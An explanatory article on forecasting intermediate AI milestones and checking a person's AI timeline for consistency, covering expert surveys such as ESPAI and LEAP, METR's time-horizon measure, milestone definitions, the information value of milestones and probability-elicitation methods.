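# Forecasting intermediate AI milestones and testing whether a person's timelines are consistent

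## AI timelines, milestones and the surveys that ask about them

An AI timeline is a person's set of beliefs about when artificial intelligence will reach given levels of capability. Most public argument is about the end state, the final capability on the timeline, such as AI that can do every human job. Researchers have surveyed one another about end states since the early 1970s. Many now also ask about intermediate milestones, which are capabilities that people expect to arrive earlier, such as a robot that can wire a new house or a program that can do a month of software work without help. Forecasters use the term elicitation for drawing out such beliefs with structured questions. The answers are themselves forecasts, and they can also be used to test whether a person's timeline is consistent, because the dates a person gives for the milestones have to fit with the date they give for the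 end state.

A person's forecasts may be consistent with each other and still all be wrong. The end date may also be right even if the forecasts conflict.

### What a single year leaves out

People often state a timeline as a single year. The listener then cannot tell whether that year is the earliest date the speaker takes seriously, the most likely date, or the date by which the speaker feels fairly sure the milestone will have been reached. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running list by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, includes three surveys that collected dates without probabilities, and the compilers could not say how the participants had understood the request.

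A fuller answer gives a probability for each of several dates. The table shows such answers for two invented people, Ruth and Omar, who would both say "2035" if asked when AI will be able to do every human job.

| Chance that it happens by the end of | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1% | 15% |
| 2030 | 5% | 25% |
| 2033 | 25% | 42% |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| 2037 | 75% | 54% |
| 2050 | 98% | 75% |
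| 2070 | 99% | 85% |

Each probability is cumulative, meaning it is the chance that the event happens by the end of the year in that row. The probabilities therefore never decrease as you read down a column. Subtracting an earlier row from a later one gives the chance that the event happens between the two dates. For example, Omar gives a 25% chance that it happens from 2031 to 2035 and another 25% that it happens from 2036 to 2050.

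Ruth and Omar both give the event a 50% chance of happening by 2035, so they have the same median date, but their quartiles differ. The lower quartile is the date by which a person gives the event a 25% chance of happening, and the upper quartile is the date for 75%. Ruth's quartiles are 2033 and 2037, and Omar's are 2030 and 2050. The distance between the quartiles is a simple measure of spread, which is four years for Ruth and twenty for Omar. This difference matters to someone deciding what to have ready by 2030, because Omar gives the event a 25% chance of happening by then and Ruth gives it 5%. Omar also gives a 15% chance that the event will happen after 2070 or never.

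The same terms apply to quantities. If a forecaster is asked what score AI will reach on some test in 2030, their 25th percentile is the score they think AI has a one in four chance of falling below.

"Median" has a second use, easily confused with the first. Reports on surveys often give the forecast of "the median expert", the person whose answer is in the middle when researchers put everyone's answers to a question in order. A group's answers can spread out both because each member is unsure and because the members disagree.

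A published timeline also reflects the date it was made and usually assumes some condition, so it can mislead when quoted without them. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its timelines several times a year. In August 2026 one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term roughly means a system that a company would choose to rely on alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely to arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

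### Why ask about milestones

A forecast about an end state may take decades to prove right or wrong. Milestone questions resolve sooner, while the forecaster can still learn from the answer. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check a forecaster's calibration, which is whether the things the forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Among other things, they suggest supporting forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones.

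Milestones are also easier to picture than the automation of every human job, which covers thousands of occupations, most of them unfamiliar to any given respondent. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked AI researchers to name milestones they expected, or evidence that would considerably change their minds, and the replies were fairly concrete. One participant would look for an AI that writes 10,000 lines of code with every line correct. Several pointed to the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR measures as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Researchers can describe what either development would look like and reason from that when choosing a date.

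The remaining reason is that when a person dates several milestones as well as the end state, their answers can be checked for consistency. For example, anyone who gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every human job by 2035 must give at least a 50% chance that it will be able to wire a house by then, because electricians' work is among those jobs. Other combinations of answers are logically possible but still need explaining, such as several milestones in quick succession followed by a thirty-year wait for the end state.

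However, milestones may be weak evidence about the end state. AI developers may reach one with methods that don't lead to further progress, as when a system does very well on a test but poorly at the everyday work the test's designers had in mind. The AI Futures Project ran into this problem with its first method, which used METR's time horizon to predict the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call that method serviceable but admit that it is unclear which time horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to such a system. They added two other intermediate measures, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to engineers at AI companies, and they prefer the speed-up.

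A result from 2025 supports the same conclusion. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's developments about as well as people who expected it later. If so, one year of milestones could not show whose date for human-level AI was better, though a single year is a short trial.

The worry applies most to anyone who wants to infer an end date from a milestone. It matters less for a test of consistency, because the forecaster supplies the link between the two. Someone who thinks that time horizons have no bearing on the automation of jobs can say so, and can then give almost any pair of dates without contradiction. But when one capability includes another, as the ability to do every job includes the ability to do an electrician's, a consistent forecaster can't give the broader one an earlier date.

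### From Michie's survey to ESPAI

Surveys on human-level AI go back at least to 1972, when Michie questioned 67 computer scientists working in or near AI about a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". AI Impacts knows of 20 such surveys up to 2023, with widely varying end states. Attendees at a 2009 conference estimated when a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. A few years later, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Many of the definitions don't specify whether the machine must be as cheap as a human worker.

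The two definitions that matter most for what follows come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs among published AI researchers. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do every task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives once the same is true of every occupation. For both, respondents are to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". FAOL could therefore arrive while everyone still had a job. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as also requiring economic deployment, but the question's wording excludes that requirement. As Grace and colleagues observe, an occupation is more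 or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI would seem to imply FAOL, or nearly so.

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first ESPAI with three collaborators (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people replied. The 2022 round drew 738 respondents from the same two conferences. For 2023, the team expanded the pool to six publication venues, wrote to around 20,000 researchers and heard from 2,778, or 15% of those they reached. They paid respondents and kept the invitation vague about the topic so that people with strong views on AI risk would not dominate the responses.

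Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire, chosen at random. In 2023, 1,714 people got the HLMI question and 774 got the FAOL question. The HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group had no such instruction, and first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, along with a fifth that they expected to be among the last. The survey also had 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to replicating a machine learning paper. Each person answered for four of them, which yielded about 250 estimates per task. This keeps the survey short but makes consistency harder to test, because comparing dates across the full list means comparing answers from different people.

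Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability for every milestone. Half answered fixed-years questions, usually giving the probability that the milestone would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half answered fixed-probabilities questions, giving the years by which they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. The choice of format affects the answers. The researchers then fitted a smooth gamma distribution curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves year by year. If Ruth and Omar were the only respondents, the average for 2030 would be 15%, which is neither person's own forecast. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging both take judgement, so the published curve depends partly on the analysts' choices.

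In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace mentions a later round, run in 2024, with results "coming soon". None seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 ESPAI is the latest with published results. It is no longer the largest survey of AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) had more than 4,000 respondents, though it focused more on attitudes to AI than on dates. Grace, who leads the rival ESPAI, puts that survey's response rate at 4% and considers its methods weaker.

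### LEAP, Metaculus and the AI Digest survey

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly, whereas ESPAI surveys a large field at long intervals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and specialists from policy organisations. The institute chose the sort of people policymakers would consult, while ESPAI's organisers write to every author they can find. About 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Most of the superforecasters earned that name by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by the US government. On many questions, panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts,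 and they write out their reasons. The surveys are meant to be monthly but have run a little slower, with the eighth wave in April and May 2026.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes that wave, which asked about a milestone and an end state. The milestone was a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success on METR's software tasks. The end state was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a system on the market that meets a performance standard in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a lower bar than HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. AGI counts as having arrived once more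 than half of the panelists agree that it exists. The institute also repeated a question from the first wave to compare the same people's answers nine months apart.

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can open an account, make forecasts and revise them for as long as a question stays open. It has no fixed panel or survey dates, and the number of forecasters differs from question to question. The site combines individual forecasts into a community forecast, which changes as they do. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the site's question on the date of AGI as an example of this continual adjustment. Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding what happened, and these can be long. For example, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* mentions the many details in the criteria for a question on a general household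 robot. Metaculus also runs contests with a fixed set of participants. Wilson (2026) reports on one in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competed against AI forecasting bots.

The AI Digest survey covers the shortest period of the four. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, has run it with the AI Futures Project for 2025 and 2026. It is open to everyone, every question is optional, and 413 people took part in 2025. They forecast benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI systems), company revenues and public concern about AI for the coming year. Respondents see current figures before they answer. For a benchmark of research engineering, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) lists the best scores at the end of 2024 and the time each model had. The organisers take the median of everyone's median forecasts as the group's view and rank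 individuals on a public leaderboard once the year is over.

The survey's questions reflect a particular theory of AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the survey helps to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. Respondents also give a date for "HLMI", which the AI Futures Project uses to mean AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. An AI that could not do physical work such as wiring a house might meet that definition, so the HLMI dates from this survey and from ESPAI refer to different milestones.

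## Choosing and defining a milestone

A milestone is useful to a forecaster if people can agree on whether AI has reached it, and if reaching it would change what the forecaster expects next. Few milestones meet both conditions well. Anyone can check a test score, but a forecaster who already expected the score learns little from it. An AI that could replace a company's researchers would change many people's timelines, but they might argue for months about whether the AI could actually do that.

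### Named tasks and benchmark scores

The simplest kind of milestone is a task described in words. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 neural networks would "generate coherent 5-min films", write publishable books of 50,000 words, and review papers better than most peer reviewers. These milestones are easy to picture, but someone has to decide what counts as "coherent" or "publishable". His prediction that AI would beat any human at writing multi-step plans was controversial enough that he added notes to it. He meant that the AI's plans would be better than any one person's across a wide range of fields, not necessarily better than the best specialist's in each.

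A benchmark score leaves less to interpret. In a pilot survey, METR asked forecasters to suppose that AI had scored 1.4 on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering tasks. One participant described 1.4 as roughly the average of the best human scores. Another thought AI had at least an even chance of reaching it, partly because developers end up training for a test even when they don't mean to. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark and still do disappointing work. Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities.

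### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon, such as LEAP's eight hours at 80% success, turns results on many tasks into a single length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group arrives at such a figure:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
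2. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR relies on estimates instead.
3. It runs the AI on each task six times and checks the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.
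5. It reads off the length at which the curve passes through 50% or 80%.

One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of only two. A milestone that gives the hours without the success rate is therefore badly incomplete.

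The hours measure how hard a task is by how long a person would need, and the AI itself usually finishes several times faster. The person is new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and someone who already knew the code would need less time. An AI with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

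METR (2026) put the usual error in its time-horizon estimates at a factor of about two in each direction, so an estimate of eight hours is compatible with four or sixteen. Horizons also vary by kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

The set of tasks changes too. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this larger set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),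 the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Anyone writing a question about a future time horizon should therefore name the set of tasks or specify what happens if METR replaces it.

The difficulty added by a tenfold increase in task length also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

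Ngo proposed a broader scale before METR published its measure. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would sit exams and diagnose patients, a one-day AGI would develop new apps, and a one-month AGI would found a company or write an operating system. A one-year AGI would beat experts at nearly everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into shorter parts. Ngo's standard is much higher than METR's, so an AI with a time horizon of many hours on software tasks could fail to be a one-hour AGI.

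One reader objected that a task's length matters less than what a person does with the time. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a month, but he expected AI to do the first soon and thought language models could not do the second at all. Ngo replied that a good summary also takes original thought. He expected AI to become capable of tasks of the same length at closer dates than people would otherwise guess, though not all at once. METR's figures for coffee and for visual computer use support the objection, at least when the tasks come from different fields.

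### Speed-ups and decision thresholds

A milestone can also be a speed-up, meaning how much faster people work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 over the older model. The speed-up over people working without AI would be different, so whoever writes a forecasting question has to specify the baseline.

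Estimates of the same speed-up can also differ widely. Lifland and colleagues cite an earlier METR study that found AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, gave an average estimate of 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2 for engineers at AI companies. He assumes that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, and that the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Starting from 1.2 instead would move the date to the spring of 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to the autumn of 2027.

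The Automated Coder is itself a decision threshold, because it is defined by a company's choice between its engineers and its coding AI. That choice reflects cost, reliability and all the parts of the job that benchmarks leave out. But no company is likely to face the choice, so someone has to guess what a company would do. In August 2026 the three forecasters gave median dates for this milestone of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

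### What a definition has to settle

A forecast that a robot will be able to wire a new house by 2032 could mean one demonstration in a laboratory or robots at work on building sites. The gap between feasibility and deployment may be short or long. In comments on a 2023 debate, Kokotajlo expected AI to be doing 99% of AI research about a day after it became able to, unless someone deliberately slowed things down. He expected the wider economy to take longer, because companies would have to build robots and find enough computing power. Another commenter guessed that businesses in general would take a decade, give or take five years.

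The forecaster also has to say which humans the robot must match, because an apprentice, a licensed electrician and a keen homeowner would set different standards. Ngo chose experts for his scale because most people have so little experience of most tasks that beating them means little.

Including a cost condition in a milestone's definition can move its date by years. A robot that wires a house for ten times an electrician's fee would meet a definition that ignores price but fail the cost conditions of both HLMI and LEAP's AGI.

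Reliability matters at least as much, since an 80% success rate is too low for work such as electrical wiring, where mistakes are dangerous. METR doesn't report time horizons for success rates above 80%. Measuring a time horizon at 99% would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could make the result unreliable.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the milestone has been reached, and some milestones have no established judge. One example is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI "dramatically" accelerating AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this threshold has two parts. Capabilities must be improving, or expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research, rather than more computing power, must also be a plausible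 cause.

In early November 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A twofold threshold is in the middle of that range, so reasonable judges could disagree about whether Anthropic had met it. Outsiders would struggle to settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

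A judge may also give a hedged answer. For example, METR (2026) said it was uncertain whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. A good question specifies in advance how to treat such an answer.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Metaculus has a long-running question on when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI". Its criteria are unusually specific. A single system must do all of the following:

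- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former competition for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
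- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The milestone arrives only when the last condition is met. Language models were good at school mathematics and at working out what pronouns refer to years ago, but their developers have had much less reason to make the same system learn an old video game or to keep exam papers out of its training data. The date may therefore depend on one of these side requirements, even though the title suggests a forecast about general intelligence.

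Bundling also makes the probability easy to overestimate. The chance of meeting all four conditions by a given year can't be higher than the chance of meeting the least likely one, and it may be much lower. If a forecaster gives each condition an 80% chance, the chance of meeting all four is 80% if they are always met or missed together, but only 41% if they are independent. Asking for a separate date for each condition would show which one the forecaster expects to be met last. It would also help explain the gap between the date for this question and the date for Metaculus's stricter question on general AI.

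### How much a milestone would change a forecast

A well-defined milestone may still be of little use to a forecaster. Its usefulness depends on how much reaching or missing it would change the forecast for the end state.

Suppose Ana gives a 40% chance that the end state will arrive by 2035, and a 50% chance that some milestone will arrive by 2028. If the milestone arrives by then, she will raise her 40% to 60%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 20%. These numbers are consistent, because she considers the two outcomes equally likely and the average of 60% and 20% is 40%.

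Forecasters often score a probability by its squared error: the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With a forecast of 0.4, Ana expects an error of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Once she knows about the milestone, she expects 0.24 if it arrived and 0.16 if it didn't, which averages 0.20. The milestone is therefore worth a reduction of 0.04. In general, if the milestone has probability m, the end state has probability p, and the two conditional forecasts are a and b, the reduction is

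m(a − p)² + (1 − m)(b − p)²

The table compares this milestone with two others.

| Chance of the milestone | Forecast if it arrives | Forecast if it doesn't | Cut in expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 42% | 38% | 0.0004 |
| 2% | 90% | 39% | 0.005 |

The second milestone changes Ana's forecast a tenth as much as the first and is worth a hundredth as much. The third would be dramatic if it happened, but Ana thinks it so unlikely that waiting for it is worth about an eighth as much as waiting for the first. These values depend on Ana's own probabilities. If her conditional forecasts are poor, updating on a milestone could make her final forecast worse.

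A milestone's value also depends on which end state is being forecast. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, he thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate all AI research. He thinks an intelligence explosion, in which progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, is only moderately more likely, because a shortage of computing power could still hold it back.

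Another way to find informative milestones is to write two scenarios and look for where they differ. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* does this with a slow scenario, in which AI has not transformed the world by 2035, and a fast one, in which AGI could arrive soon after 2028. Signs of the fast scenario include agents that work for hours on the open internet and training methods that carry over from mathematics to tasks without clear right answers. The author thought the most important sign was probably how much AI speeds up AI research, but looked for others because people outside the AI companies might not be able to see that speedup.

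### The conditional trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk about whether AI would cause human extinction before 2100. Their ranking of milestones therefore doesn't carry over to timelines, but the method could.

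In an interview of about an hour, each person gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it, usually at three successive dates. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each question. The team used these forecasts, along with rankings by colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose 13 questions for a longer survey. The team asked the same superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each, and eleven experts answered a few questions each.

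For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if the event happened. The survey software checked that the answers were compatible. Someone contradicts themselves if they give extinction a 1% chance, the event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the event happens, because the last two numbers imply at least a 2% chance of extinction.

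The researchers scored each question with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, instead of squared error. They reported each score as the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. On that scale, the first two milestones in Ana's table would score about 13% and 0.1%.

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. The highest-scoring interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, scored 6.3%. The highest-scoring popular question scored 0.28%, and another, about machines matching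 human intelligence, scored 0.14%.

With eight people, one strong opinion can decide an average, and the researchers say this helped at least one leading question. The screening may also have discarded good questions. As a check, the team had included two questions picked at random from the bottom half, and the experts gave one of them their second-highest score. The two groups also started far apart, with average extinction forecasts of 0.25% for the superforecasters and 16.8% for the experts, so the study can't separate forecasting skill from prior opinion.

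### METR's pilot survey

METR's 2025 pilot with the same institute is more directly about timelines. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would see as large a relative increase in "effective compute" as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, a model that uses twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, represents a fourfold increase.

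The median forecast for the threefold acceleration was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Participants then forecast again, supposing that AI had reached various milestones. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. Reaching this milestone would therefore bring the groups closer, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their forecasts. Reaching the RE-Bench score would have changed either group's forecasts little, since many participants already expected AI to reach it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

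The experts and superforecasters agreed on the pace of research but not on its effects. The survey covered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. It may have come partly from how the milestone was defined, because most experts took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on this.

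METR's later finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic can't be directly compared with these forecasts, because it is based on an index of capabilities instead of effective compute and compares progress with a more recent period.

### Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil

In 2023, Habryka hosted *AI Timelines*, a written debate between three forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median forecast of 4 years until AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy gave a median of 13 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40.

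Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario to find out what would change the forecasters' minds. Each forecaster gave a probability for AGI by 2027 at the outset and again at each stage, assuming everything up to that point had happened.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outset | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 that can use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
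| 2. Mid-2024: the model becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model plays some video games decently on its first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions treat it as a co-worker, and AI researchers get twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: it does basically all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

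Stage 4 would move Kokotajlo and Cotra the most. Erdil would still be at 30% then and would jump to 95% at stage 5. This surprised Cotra, since an AI that does research might not be able to do everything else. Erdil said he had pictured an AI running the whole laboratory. If it did only the research, he would be far below 95% and might hardly move from 30%. One ambiguous phrase could therefore account for most of his jump.

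Erdil's forecasts also limit how likely he can consistently think the scenario is. If he thinks AGI by 2027 would be 95% likely given the first five stages, but only 6% likely overall, he can give those stages at most about a 6% chance of happening. For Kokotajlo, the same calculation gives at most 53%. Reaching stage 5 would change Erdil's forecast a great deal, but he didn't expect it to happen.

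Cotra suggested a milestone that Erdil found more useful, in which an AI trained on many platform and adventure games becomes decent at its first shooting game within an hour of play. Erdil said seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards her view. Kokotajlo did not think his timeline depended on it.

Over dinner, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a milestone to bet on. Kokotajlo has many ideas for machine learning experiments but doesn't write code himself. The milestone is reached when AI assistants can replace engineers and build most of these experiments while he designs them and interprets the results. He thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. They agreed that Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within 4 years, and that Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it didn't. The milestone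 is informative because of this agreement and because their forecasts differed. It is loosely defined, though, and Kokotajlo is the person best placed to judge it.

By early 2025 two of the three had shortened their timelines. Cotra did so mainly because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She would have shortened hers further if AI had also become good at booking flights and shopping, which she had expected to happen before it could do hour-long programming tasks. Erdil went from 40 years to 30. As evidence, he singled out AI companies' revenue, which Kokotajlo's scenario did not include.

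## Getting a date or a probability for one milestone

Even when a milestone is clearly defined, the date a person gives for it depends partly on how the question is asked. Decision analysts, who advise organisations on choices under uncertainty, have studied this problem since the 1960s and call the task of eliciting such estimates probability encoding. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes the practice of a group at the Stanford Research Institute, and *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) gives instructions for the group's interviewers.

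The manual recommends a live interview in five stages. The interviewer looks for motives that could distort the answers, defines the quantity, finds out what information the person is relying on, asks for the numbers, and checks that the person believes the result. The definition has to pass a "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future should be able to answer with a single number without asking what the question means. "When will robots be able to wire houses?" fails because it doesn't specify whether one house is enough.

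Most AI surveys use online forms instead, so nobody is there to notice a misunderstanding or to ask a respondent to think again.

### Three ways to ask about house wiring

One of ESPAI's 39 tasks is to "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home". The task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to, so the milestone can arrive before anyone builds a robot that can do it. In 2023, the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that the task would be feasible within 17 years, or by about 2040. Suppose that in December 2026 an interviewer asks Priya, an invented robotics engineer, about this milestone in three ways.

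With fixed-years questions, the interviewer chooses the years and Priya supplies the probabilities. When asked about the next 10, 20 and 50 years, she answers 30% by 2036, 70% by 2046 and 92% by 2076. Her median must be between 2036 and 2046, but she hasn't said where. The remaining 8% covers both later dates and "never", and she doesn't have to separate the two.

With fixed-probabilities questions, the interviewer chooses the probabilities and Priya supplies the years. In the task questions of its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked how many years until there is "a small chance (10%)", "an even chance (50%)" and "a high chance (90%)". Priya answers 4, 14 and 39 years, which puts her median in 2040. If she gave a 15% chance that robots would never be able to do the job, no year would be correct for 90%, and she would have to leave the box empty or enter an enormous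 number.

In bisection, Priya also supplies years, but she only has to judge whether two possibilities are equally likely:

1. The interviewer asks for a year that splits the chances evenly, so that the milestone is as likely to arrive by the end of that year as it is to arrive later or never. Priya says 2040. The interviewer asks which side she would rather bet on, and she has no preference, so 2040 is her median.
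2. The interviewer asks her to suppose that the milestone arrives by the end of 2040, and to split that period evenly. She says 2034, which becomes her lower quartile.
3. The interviewer asks her to suppose instead that it hasn't arrived by then, and to split the remaining chances. She says 2050, which becomes her upper quartile.
4. The interviewer checks the result. The years from 2035 to 2050 should have a 50% chance between them, the same as all earlier and later dates together with "never". Priya finds that she would rather bet on the middle range. That means she gives it more than 50%, so her quartiles are too far apart. She moves them to 2035 and 2048 and no longer has a preference.

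Priya's final answers from the three methods are consistent, because one smooth curve could pass through all of them. Another person might give a 70% chance by 2046 in one format and a median of 2050 in another, which is a contradiction. Asking the same person in two formats is therefore a simple test of consistency.

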